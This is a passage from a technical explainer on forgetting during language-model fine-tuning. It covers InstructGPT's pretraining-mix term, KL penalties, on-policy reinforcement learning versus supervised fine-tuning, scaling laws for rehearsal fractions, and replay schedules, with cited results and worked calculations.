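The researchers also used SQuADv2 and DROP to choose $\gamma$, so HellaSwag and translation are fairer evidence. They tuned this weight on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where values of 20 or more recovered the losses on both reading tests. Raising it further reduced the reward, but a single value of 27.8 worked acceptably for all three sizes. The pretraining loss didn't prevent forgetting permanently. When they trained the small model for 512,000 episodes, with three random seeds, its scores on the two reading tests began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

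### Why a stronger KL penalty did worse

The KL penalty also discourages drift, but raising its coefficient $\beta$ was not an adequate substitute for the pretraining data. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising $\beta$ as high as 2, 100 times their usual value. They used the original GPT-3 as the reference for the penalty, so that it would pull the model back toward its pretrained state and not just toward the supervised one. The reward dropped sharply, and performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. Using the supervised model as the reference gave similar results.

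The reward suffers because the penalty applies to exactly the responses that training is supposed to change. For a reward with a KL penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and raters' preferences give one of them a lead of one point. At $\beta = 0.02$, the optimal policy makes it $e^{50}$ times as likely as the other, so the model should practically always choose it. At $\beta = 2$, the ratio is only $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A model that follows such a policy has learned very little from the raters.

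The penalty does not restore the lost abilities because it compares the two models only on responses to customer prompts, most of which ask for writing, brainstorming or chat. Few involve French news sentences or questions about census figures, so the model's predictions on such text can change without directly increasing the penalty. The pretraining term covers a much broader range of text, none of which the reward model scores. Keeping old predictions and learning new responses therefore conflict only where they require different values for the same weights.

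Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining distribution is critical, but their comparison changed both the loss and the data, and they didn't try a KL penalty computed on pretraining text. Marek and colleagues did something close to this in their later experiment with chip-description code, where a KL penalty on general text removed nearly all the forgetting. This supports the view that the problem was the choice of text, not the KL penalty itself.

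PPO-ptx still needs its KL penalty. Even with pretraining data mixed in, people rated the model's outputs poorly at KL coefficients of $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 2$, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. The pretraining data also made the model less sensitive to the learning rate. On the two smaller models, plain PPO diverged at every tested rate above $8.05 \times 10^{-6}$.

Raters showed little preference between PPO and PPO-ptx on prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT models. On prompts written for GPT-3, which mostly don't read like instructions, they liked PPO-ptx slightly less than PPO at the larger model sizes. Recovering the lost abilities therefore had little effect on raters' preferences, but raters were mainly judging which response was better, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that pretraining text could also make some undesirable behavior more likely.

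### What later training did with the term

Other developers took up PPO-ptx within a year or so. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) repeats the objective as an option for preserving language skills and knowledge. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes using it and reports, as OpenAI had, that there must be much more pretraining data than reinforcement learning data and that the weight on the pretraining loss has to fall within a range. Too large a weight kept the model from learning behavior that the reward model scored highly, while too small a weight hardly reduced the alignment tax.

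The Qwen team reported that, with their reward model, the KL penalty alone prevented losses on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They mention only code and mathematics as exceptions. OpenAI's penalty, by contrast, had failed on reading comprehension. The Qwen report gives no scores for this claim, so it is hard to compare with OpenAI's sweep, but it makes it less likely that a KL penalty always fails on reading tests.

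The tax also varies between projects. Anthropic's 2022 study of reinforcement learning from human feedback covered models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the training lowered the smaller models' benchmark scores but raised those of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all tests, without any pretraining gradients. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model fell a great deal under plain PPO.

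Researchers outside the large laboratories usually can't copy PPO-ptx, since they don't have the pretraining data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the term, including its name, but computes it on the supervised fine-tuning examples:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{PTX}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr].$$

The loss has the same form, but it is now computed on data from the previous stage of fine-tuning. This should help the model remember how to follow instructions. Whether it also preserves abilities that the instruction data don't exercise, such as translation, depends on how much those abilities share with the ones the data do exercise.

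A likelihood term of this kind has another use in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the loss for one such method, SimPO, as

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-1\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Only the gap between the two log-probabilities matters. If both start at −10 and training moves them to −20 for the preferred answer and −25 for the rejected one, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.02, even though the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less likely. Adding $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, with some weight $\alpha$, penalizes this. It works like the pretraining term, except that it protects the preferred answers in the new data and offers no direct protection to anything the model learned earlier.

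### On-policy training and the need for the term

Two research groups reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning often causes little forgetting even without pretraining data. Both traced this to on-policy training, in which the model learns from outputs it has just generated. Supervised fine-tuning normally uses a fixed set of answers instead.

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was success or failure, with no KL penalty. To compare GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, they trained dozens of models with different settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier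 abilities. This guards against blaming supervised fine-tuning for the effects of a badly chosen learning rate. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on earlier abilities hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown). They then measured the gain on that task and the average drop on the others, including a mathematics test and two safety tests. In supervised fine-tuning the models learned from correct answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama.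 A negative drop means improvement, and all figures are percentage points:

| Model | Trained on | Gain, supervised | Drop, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Drop, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
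| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In one extreme case, supervised fine-tuning on Countdown cut the Llama model's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of general conversation from 41.6% to zero. After reinforcement learning on the same task, the win rate was 42.0%.

The KL penalty contributed little to this. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero and found a similar balance of gains and drops in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. GRPO's reward scaling wasn't responsible either, since models trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, learned less but forgot almost as little. Shenfeld and colleagues ruled out learning from wrong answers as the cause. Reinforcement learning on only correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs of right and wrong answers, caused about as much forgetting as supervised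 fine-tuning.

A small example shows why a model drifts less when it learns from its own outputs. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, a correct answer in words 30% of the time and a correct answer in symbols 10% of the time. If we sample its answers and keep only the correct ones, 75% are in words and 25% in symbols, which preserves the model's original preference for words. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution $q$ is the closest to the original $p$, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\Vert p)$, among all distributions that are always correct. Here the divergence is $\ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$. Matching a supervised dataset whose answers are all correct and in symbols requires a divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ for the same perfect score, because the model must also stop answering in words, which was harmless. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human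 Feedback* (2025) presents the same contrast as a difference in whether the samples come from the target distribution or the model itself.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task, predicts how much any method will forget. Their clearest evidence comes from a small network that was first trained to recognize digits and clothing, then trained only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many solutions were equally good. Divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. When the researchers computed the perfect labeling closest to the original model and used it for supervised fine-tuning, the network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning,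 so the choice of target answers mattered more than the algorithm.

Divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in language models. It accounted for 71% of the variation in their own experiments. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, the correlation was only 0.52, and a larger divergence didn't always go with more forgetting.

They also found that a model can forget even when it is fine-tuned on its own correct answers, generated before training began. By the argument above, these answers are the closest correct target, yet the smallest Llama model dropped by 34.6 points on other tasks after training on such answers to MMLU questions. Its divergence from the original model was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO, so training had evidently moved it well past the target, perhaps because it memorized the particular answers in the sample. Generating fresh answers at the start of every pass through the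 data reduced the forgetting to little or none, and took less computation than generating them at every step.

These findings make InstructGPT's losses harder to explain, because PPO is also on-policy. The model learned from its own responses, under a KL penalty, and still lost 18 points on SQuADv2. One possible reason for the difference is that the models in the 2025 studies had already learned to follow instructions, so part of the damage may have happened before the studies' first measurements. But *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretrained models and found general abilities almost unchanged, whereas every recipe that included ordinary supervised fine-tuning lost 5 to 8 percentage points.

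The reward is a more likely explanation. Learning to solve arithmetic puzzles changes a narrow part of a model's behavior, while InstructGPT's reward model scored the tone, length and content of answers to almost any request. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new behavior was far from anything the model already did. Neither of the 2025 studies used rewards learned from human preferences, so neither shows that the pretraining term is unnecessary in such training.

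*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) provides a more direct test for training on reasoning. It compared reinforcement learning with and without added pretraining text in eight configurations, averaging two runs of each. The added text lowered the loss on held-out pretraining data in all eight and raised the average score on general benchmarks in seven, but every change in that average was smaller than 0.7 percentage points. Accuracy on reasoning problems, which the reinforcement learning was supposed to improve, fell in most comparisons. Both versions also mixed in examples from midtraining, a stage of training on more selected data that comes late in pretraining or just after it, so these results show the effect of adding pretraining text to training that already included rehearsal.

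## How much pretraining data is enough: scaling laws for forgetting

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's rehearsal fractions, 10% in supervised fine-tuning and 89% in reinforcement learning, after trying a handful of values. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Béthune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) instead looked for a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of data. Theirs predicts how much fine-tuning raises the loss on pretraining text. They concluded that a rehearsal fraction of 1% is enough to stop a model from forgetting its pretraining data.

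### 1,500 fine-tuning runs

Béthune and colleagues at Apple pretrained language models with 41 million, 109 million, 334 million, 665 million and 1.27 billion parameters on RedPajama-V2, a large collection of web text. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 kinds of text from the Pile, another public collection. These included arXiv papers, GitHub code, Enron emails and mathematics problems. To imitate a developer with little data, they kept only 300,000, 900,000, 3 million, 9 million or 30 million tokens of each kind. They tested every combination with rehearsal fractions of 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%, for a total of 1,500 runs.

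The training program draws each sequence in a batch at random from the pretraining set with probability $p$ (the rehearsal fraction) and from the target text otherwise. With 32 sequences per batch, a rehearsal fraction of 1% gives about one pretraining sequence every three batches.

The target sets are so small that the models train on them many times. Loss on held-out target text falls, then rises as the model starts to memorize. The researchers took both measurements at the lowest point of that loss. Loss on pretraining text keeps rising as fine-tuning goes on, so a developer who trains past that point should expect more forgetting than the law predicts. The researchers also held the learning rate at a thirtieth of its pretraining peak.

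### The two laws

For the loss on held-out target text, they used a form that other researchers had proposed for fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{ft}} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha} D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_{\text{ft}}$ is the number of distinct target tokens. The constants $A$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ differ for each kind of text. The rehearsal fraction $p$ does not appear because it barely changed this loss.

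Their law for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is new:

$$L_{\text{pt}} = L_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)N\bigr)^{\alpha}} + E.$$

$L_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, and $B$ measures how much rehearsal helps. The other constants have the same names as before but separate values. Larger models forget less. More target data increases forgetting because the model trains longer before its target loss stops improving.

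Consider fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of arXiv papers, where $A = 1523$, $B = 544$, $\alpha = 0.74$, $\beta = 0.30$ and $E = 0.06$. Without rehearsal, the law predicts that the pretraining loss of the smallest model rises by

$$\frac{1523 \times (3\times10^{7})^{0.30}}{(4.1\times10^{7})^{0.74}} + 0.06 \approx 0.62 + 0.06 = 0.68.$$

With 1% rehearsal, $1 + Bp$ is 6.44, and $6.44^{0.74}$ is about 3.97. The 0.62 shrinks to 0.16 and the total to 0.22. For the largest model, the total falls from 0.11 to 0.07. The same calculation for mathematics problems gives a different picture. (The published constants are rounded, so all these figures are approximate.)

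| Target text, 30 million tokens | Model | Rise at 0% | Rise at 1% | Rise at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 41 million | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| | 1.27 billion | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics problems | 41 million | 1.82 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| | 1.27 billion | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Every predicted rise is at least 0.06, the value of $E$. Béthune and colleagues attribute this floor to the learning rate, which was very low at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning raises it again, which undoes some of the last improvement from pretraining. Further training on pretraining data alone would do the same, so rehearsal cannot remove this part of the rise.

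The fitted constants imply that mixing in 1% pretraining data cuts the part of forgetting that rehearsal can remove by a factor of about 2 for Wikipedia, 4 for arXiv and 28 for mathematics, with a median of 3.6 across the 12 kinds of text. "Prevents forgetting" is therefore a fair description for mathematics and for the largest model, which would have forgotten little anyway, but it is too strong for a 41-million-parameter model fine-tuned on arXiv papers, whose pretraining loss still rises by 0.22.

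The law fits well, with an average gap between predicted and measured loss of 0.49% of the measured loss for pretraining text and 0.89% for target text. When the researchers fitted the laws only to models of up to 334 million parameters and up to 3 million target tokens, they still predicted the results for the two larger models on the two larger target sets to within 0.83% and 2.01%. But these are percentages of the whole loss, not of the rise. If the pretraining loss is around 3, an error of 0.49% is about 0.015, while the benefit of 1% rehearsal for the largest model on arXiv papers is only 0.04. The law is therefore more useful for distinguishing a large rise from a small one than for choosing between rehearsal fractions for a large model.

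The target law predicts the same loss at every rehearsal fraction, which on arXiv papers is 2.16 for the smallest model and 1.78 for the largest. The equation assumes that the fraction has no effect, but the measured curves support this. With 1% rehearsal, the lowest target loss hardly changed, though the models needed more steps to reach it. When target data was scarce, a little rehearsal even lowered the loss. The runs stopped at 5%, so they don't show that larger fractions would also leave the target loss nearly unchanged.

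### Why so little can be enough

Béthune and colleagues explain the result in terms of capacity. In their equation, rehearsal multiplies the size of the model by $1+Bp$. With 1% rehearsal on arXiv papers, the 41-million-parameter model forgets as much as a 264-million-parameter model would without rehearsal. They interpret this as a small share of the parameters still handling the old task very efficiently, because the pretrained model is already well suited to it. They based this interpretation on the fitted equation and didn't examine what individual parameters do.

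A simple calculation suggests another reason. Suppose that the weights move a distance $\delta$ from their pretrained values along some direction. The target loss is lowest at $\delta^*$ and has curvature $a$, and the pretraining loss is lowest at zero and has curvature $h$. The mixed loss is then lowest at

$$\delta = \frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,h}\;\delta^{*}.$$

If $h$ is 1,000 times $a$, so that moving does great harm to the old task for little benefit to the new one, 1% rehearsal lets the weights go only 9% of the way. The rise in pretraining loss grows with the square of the distance, so it is less than 1% of what it would be without rehearsal. If $h$ equals $a$, the weights go 99% of the way and rehearsal makes almost no difference. A small fraction would thus block changes that barely help the new task and allow those that matter to it, which would explain how rehearsal protects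 the old task with little harm to the new one. This explanation works only if much of the drift in real networks harms the old task far more than it helps the new one, and the calculation doesn't show whether it does.

Rehearsal at 1% also requires very little text. In one run, the target loss reached its lowest point after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen about 600,000 pretraining tokens. The main experiments never repeated rehearsal text, but a separate test with the smallest model limited the supply to between 32,000 and 3.2 million tokens. A small supply was enough when there was little target data, because training was short. With more target data, the model trained on the same rehearsal text many times, memorized it, and forgot more of everything else.

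The variety of the rehearsed text matters as well as its amount. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports a test on a model that had learned facts about people from their biographies. At the same rehearsal fraction, rehearsing one biography of each person led to noticeably less forgetting than rehearsing two biographies of half the people.

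### What a low pretraining loss can miss

Béthune and colleagues define fine-tuning broadly enough to include instruction tuning, but they trained their models only on ordinary documents, not to answer questions or follow a style. Their largest model was also small by current standards. The scaling law applies even less to reinforcement learning like InstructGPT's, where a separate weight, rather than the rehearsal fraction, sets the strength of the pretraining term.

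A model can also lose skills when its average loss rises only slightly. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both loss and accuracy after continuing the pretraining of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model on legal text. Without rehearsal, the loss on general text rose by 0.55, and accuracy fell by an average of 12.2 points across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and other languages. Taking 10% of the training data from Nemotron's own pretraining data removed 77% of the rise in loss but only 45% of the drop in accuracy. Taking 50% removed 96% of the rise in loss, but accuracy was still down 3.6 points.

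### Larger fractions for larger corpora

Continued pretraining uses the same next-token loss as in the Apple experiments, but on hundreds of billions of new tokens instead of a few million. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) expected this to cause more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, for which Scialom and colleagues (2022) had reported that 1% rehearsal was largely sufficient. Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continued on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web text. Rehearsal replaced some of the new text, so runs with and without it used the same amount of compute.

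| Rehearsal fraction (tokens) | Rise in Pile loss, English | Loss on new English text | Rise in Pile loss, German | Loss on new German text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 2.50 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 2.50 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 2.51 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.51 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 0.16 | 1.16 |
| 50% | −0.01 | 2.54 | 0.07 | 1.22 |

The first 1% of replayed data again reduced forgetting more than any later 1%. It removed two thirds of the forgetting when the new data was English and about half when it was German, though the remaining half of the 1.39 increase in loss was still large. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for English and 25% for German, since higher fractions gave a similar average loss but left less room for new text. At 25%, the average of the English and German losses was 1.75, the same as for a model trained from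 scratch on all 500 billion tokens.

Others have used fractions of roughly this size. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that DeepSeek used 30% when it continued training DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion tokens to improve its coding, and that another team used 60% over 50 billion tokens of high-quality data.

Rehearsing old text takes more computation if it is added to the new text instead of replacing some of it. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2025) added it, so making old text a fraction $r$ of the training data multiplied the computation by $1/(1-r)$, which is 1.33 at 25% and 2 at 50%. The paper trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. For the model with 560 million parameters, 50% rehearsal lowered the final loss across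 the three languages from about 3.3 to about 3.0, close to the result of a model with twice as many parameters and no rehearsal.

They then asked whether a developer with more computing power should use it for rehearsal or for a bigger model. According to their fitted curves, going from no rehearsal to 25% was a better use of compute than enlarging the model, but going from 25% to 50% was a worse one. They also improved results, with little extra compute, by moving the weights nine tenths of the way back toward an earlier checkpoint every 500 batches.

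### Why the required fraction differs

To keep the rise in pretraining loss to 0.1, a developer needs about 1% rehearsal with Ibrahim and colleagues' English data and between 25% and 50% with their German data. The amount of old text can't explain the difference between these runs and the Apple runs, because 1% of 200 billion tokens is 2 billion, more than 3,000 times the 600,000 used in a successful Apple run.

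The amount of training probably matters most. The Apple researchers used a low learning rate throughout and stopped as soon as the target loss was lowest. Ibrahim and colleagues raised the learning rate back to its pretraining peak, because models learned the new data much better that way, and trained on all 200 or 300 billion tokens. Longer training at a higher learning rate moves the weights further, so more forgetting remains with the same share of old text. This fits Marek and colleagues' finding that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting.

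How much the new data differs from the pretraining data also matters, but not in a simple way. German text caused five times as much forgetting as English text and needed far more rehearsal. In the Apple runs, mathematics caused the most forgetting in small models, yet 1% rehearsal worked better for mathematics than for arXiv papers. Perhaps mathematics problems are unusual but narrow, so a model can learn them without losing much, whereas learning a whole language takes up capacity the model uses for English.

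Model size helps less in continued pretraining than the Apple law implies. Under that law, increasing model size from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters cuts the removable forgetting on arXiv papers by a factor of about 13. Ibrahim and colleagues compared models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on the English data. Without rehearsal, loss on the Pile rose by 0.27 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger one. With 5% rehearsal, it rose by 0.06 and 0.04, respectively. This may be because a large model has spare capacity when it learns a few million tokens, but not when it learns as many as it was pretrained on.

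### Schedules that adapt during training

No formula gives the right fraction in these larger settings, so developers have to run trials. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest short trials, because the differences between fractions show up early in training. In work from 2026, researchers try to have the training process itself determine what to rehearse, and in one case how much.

Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, kept the rehearsal fraction at about 20% and scheduled each example separately, using the algorithm behind some flashcard programs. An example that the model predicts well returns after 1 step, then 6, 15 and 38, while one it predicts badly restarts the sequence. They continued the training of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on recent changes to Wikipedia, with older articles as rehearsal data. Accuracy on questions about the old articles fell from 50.2%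 to 43.0% without rehearsal and to 46.2% with random rehearsal, but rose to 51.6% with scheduled rehearsal.

Their most striking result is on grade-school mathematics. The original model solved 77.6% of the problems. This fell to 38.8% without rehearsal and to 6.8% with random rehearsal, while scheduled rehearsal kept it at 76.7%. These scores come from one training run per method, and none of the other studies here found that random rehearsal made forgetting worse, but the drop to 6.8% would be a serious warning if random rehearsal really caused it.

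Other figures from the same experiments are odd. With a smaller model, scheduled rehearsal gave 49.6% accuracy on old articles at a fraction of 20%, but only about 23.5% at both 5% and 35%. The questions imitate a test with four answer options, where guessing would score 25%, so some of these models were probably failing to answer in the expected format. The researchers have not released their code or test questions, so the results are hard to check.

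Thede and colleagues let the fraction itself vary. Before each step, their method takes twice as many sequences as it needs, half of them new and half old, and gives each a score:

$$\rho(x) = \begin{cases} \ell_{\theta}(x) - \ell_{\text{specialist}}(x) & \text{for new text,}\\[2pt] \ell_{\theta}(x) - \ell_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{for old text,}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the current model's loss on the sequence. The specialist is a copy of the model that has already trained fully on the new data, with no concern for forgetting, so the score for new text estimates how much is left to learn. The score for old text is how much the model has forgotten. The half of the pool with the highest scores becomes the training batch. At the start nothing has been forgotten, all old text scores zero, and the model trains almost entirely on new text. Rehearsal grows as forgetting sets in,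 and reached 19% to 32% of the batch by the end of the main runs. It also goes to the material that needs it. When Nemotron learned German, the sources it was most prone to forget appeared up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the old data.

On legal text, this schedule averaged 21% rehearsal. It reached the same legal-text loss as a fixed 10% with much less forgetting, as general loss rose by 0.071 rather than 0.125. Its advantage over a fixed 20%, which is a fairer comparison, was small. General loss rose by 0.071 against 0.082, and accuracy fell by 4.9 points against 5.5. With Qwen3.5-9B, whose pretraining data is not public, the researchers rehearsed Nemotron's data instead. On German, the schedule averaged 16%. Loss rose less than with a fixed 17% (0.028 against 0.035), but accuracy fell more (6.1 points against 5.2). The researchers ran each setting once, so differences of this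 size may be noise.

The schedule also requires extra computation, starting with a complete run to train the specialist. Scoring two sequences for every one trained on then adds roughly two thirds to the computation of each step, by the usual estimate that a forward pass takes a third as much computation as a training pass. A developer could use that extra computation to test several fixed fractions instead, especially in short trials.

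Batches selected using a small model may also limit forgetting in a larger one. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches that their method chose for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learning German, then trained a 35-billion-parameter one on the same sequence. The larger model's general loss rose by 0.024, compared with 0.48 without rehearsal. Rehearsal at a fixed fraction of 32% worked about as well, with a rise of 0.027 and a slightly smaller drop in accuracy.

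## When rehearsal also improves the new task

In the experiments so far, rehearsal protected old abilities and usually left performance on the new data unchanged or slightly worse. The one exception was in the Apple runs, where a little rehearsal lowered the loss on the target data when that data was scarce. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports a larger effect of this kind. Models trained on a mix of general web text and mathematics, code or instruction-following data did better on held-out examples of the new material than models trained on the target data alone. This is surprising because mixing in general text makes the training data less like the test data.

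### Changing only the order of the data

Kotha and Liang pretrained their own models to control every stage of training. Most had 150 million parameters and the same basic design as Meta's Llama. The general text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the target data came from FineMath (mathematics), StarCoder (computer code) or Flan (instructions with answers). Each model had 4 million target tokens to learn from and trained on 4 billion tokens in all, counting repeats. The researchers measured loss on held-out target text because models this small score no better than chance on accuracy tests.

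A run of 4 billion tokens takes 1,024 training steps, and the target dataset fits into one step. A model could train on it up to 64 times in fine-tuning before overfitting. With 64 passes, standard fine-tuning would use 960 steps on C4 followed by 64 on target data. If rehearsal made up 75% of the second stage's steps, that stage would last 256 steps, 192 of them on C4, and the first stage would shrink to 768. Both models train on the same amount of C4 and repeat the target data the same number of times, but in a different order, so a lower target loss cannot come from more data or longer training.

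These experiments used rehearsal fractions of 25%, 50%, 75% and 87.5%, far above the 1% that Béthune and colleagues had recommended for limiting forgetting. Kotha and Liang drew fresh C4 text for rehearsal instead of repeating text from the first stage. They also tuned the learning rate and the number of passes for standard fine-tuning first, to make it a strong baseline.

### Measuring the gain as data efficiency

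Much as Marek and colleagues expressed forgetting as lost pretraining, Kotha and Liang converted each fall in target loss into an equivalent amount of target data. They trained models with a fixed reference strategy, which spreads the target data evenly through training, on 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million target tokens. To the results they fitted a curve,

$$L_{\text{ref}}(D) = aD^{b} + c,$$

where $D$ is the number of target tokens and $b$ is negative. If another strategy $S$ reaches a loss of $L(S)$, its effective data is the amount that the reference strategy would need to reach the same loss:

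$$D_{\text{eff}}(S) = L_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(L(S)\bigr) = \left(\frac{L(S)-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

The data efficiency of one strategy relative to another is the ratio of their effective data. For Flan, fine-tuning with rehearsal had a data efficiency of 1.87 relative to fine-tuning without it. Fine-tuning with rehearsal on 4 million target tokens was therefore about as effective as standard fine-tuning on 7.5 million. The 7.5 million figure is an estimate from the reference curve, not from a training run of that size.

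The best rehearsal fraction gave these gains:

| Target data | Rehearsal in fine-tuning | Rehearsal in mid-training | Mid-training with rehearsal and some target data moved earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

Kotha and Liang describe the improvement in fine-tuning loss as roughly constant across the three domains, yet the ratios range from 1.09 to 1.87. The ratios vary more than the improvements in loss because the same fall in loss takes a small increase in data where the reference curve is steep and a large increase where it is flat.

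The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning in the first column and mid-training without rehearsal in the other two. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the learning rate again after it has come down at the end of pretraining. It also resets the optimizer, which uses running averages of past gradients to turn gradients into weight updates. Mid-training introduces the target data before pretraining has finished, under a single learning-rate schedule and with no reset. Kotha and Liang kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and reduced it sharply over the last 10%.

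Mid-training helped more than rehearsal did. Even without rehearsal, it was 9.92 times as data-efficient as ordinary fine-tuning for StarCoder, 6.37 times for FineMath and 2.77 times for Flan. Kotha and Liang think this is probably because the learning rate doesn't have to rise again and the optimizer keeps its state. They therefore ask developers of open models to release a checkpoint from before the final drop in learning rate, along with the optimizer state.

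The benefit of rehearsal in mid-training stayed about the same at four times the model size. Models trained with rehearsal also ended with a lower loss on C4, which is the usual benefit of rehearsal.

### Why general text might help

Kotha and Liang offer two explanations, instability at the start of fine-tuning and overfitting, but the evidence for each is incomplete.

The first explanation concerns a spike in training loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning, when the data changes abruptly. Rehearsal softens the change, which could reduce the spike, and lengthens fine-tuning, which gives the model more time to recover. Kotha and Liang saw the spike in all their settings, and rehearsal made it slightly smaller. But higher learning rates made the spike larger and still led to a lower final loss, so a large spike doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. No experiment removed the spike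 to see whether the advantage of rehearsal disappeared, and Kotha and Liang say the explanation needs further study.

The second explanation is overfitting, which a linear regression in 400 dimensions illustrates. The pretraining task has a weight vector $\theta_{\text{PT}}$. The new task's weight vector, $\theta_{\text{FT}}$, is slightly different, with a random difference of variance 0.1 in each dimension, so the expected squared distance between the two vectors is $400 \times 0.1 = 40$. Each training example includes random noise with a variance of 1.

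Suppose pretraining has found $\theta_{\text{PT}}$ exactly, and fine-tuning makes the smallest change that fits all $n$ new examples. Standard results for this kind of regression give the expected squared error in the weights as

$$40\left(1-\frac{n}{400}\right) + \frac{n}{399-n}, \qquad n < 399.$$

The first term is the part of the new task that the examples don't cover, and the second comes from fitting noise. With 300 examples, the error is about $10 + 3 = 13$, well below the 40 without fine-tuning. With 390 examples, it is about $1 + 43 = 44$, so fine-tuning makes the model worse. The examples nearly determine all 400 weights, and in the directions they barely cover, a little noise changes the weights a lot. Mixing in enough pretraining examples covers those directions and keeps the weights near their old values there. In Kotha and Liang's simulations, this greatly reduced the overfitting.

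In the regression, penalizing large changes from the pretrained weights worked even better than rehearsal. If language models overfit in the same way, a suitable penalty should help them too. Kotha and Liang tried weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, but its effect was small and noisy, and it did worse than rehearsal. This is only weak evidence against the overfitting explanation, because the regression penalty pulls weights toward their pretrained values instead. Penalizing a language model's distance from its pretrained weights would be closer to what was done in the regression.

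### Two tests on larger models

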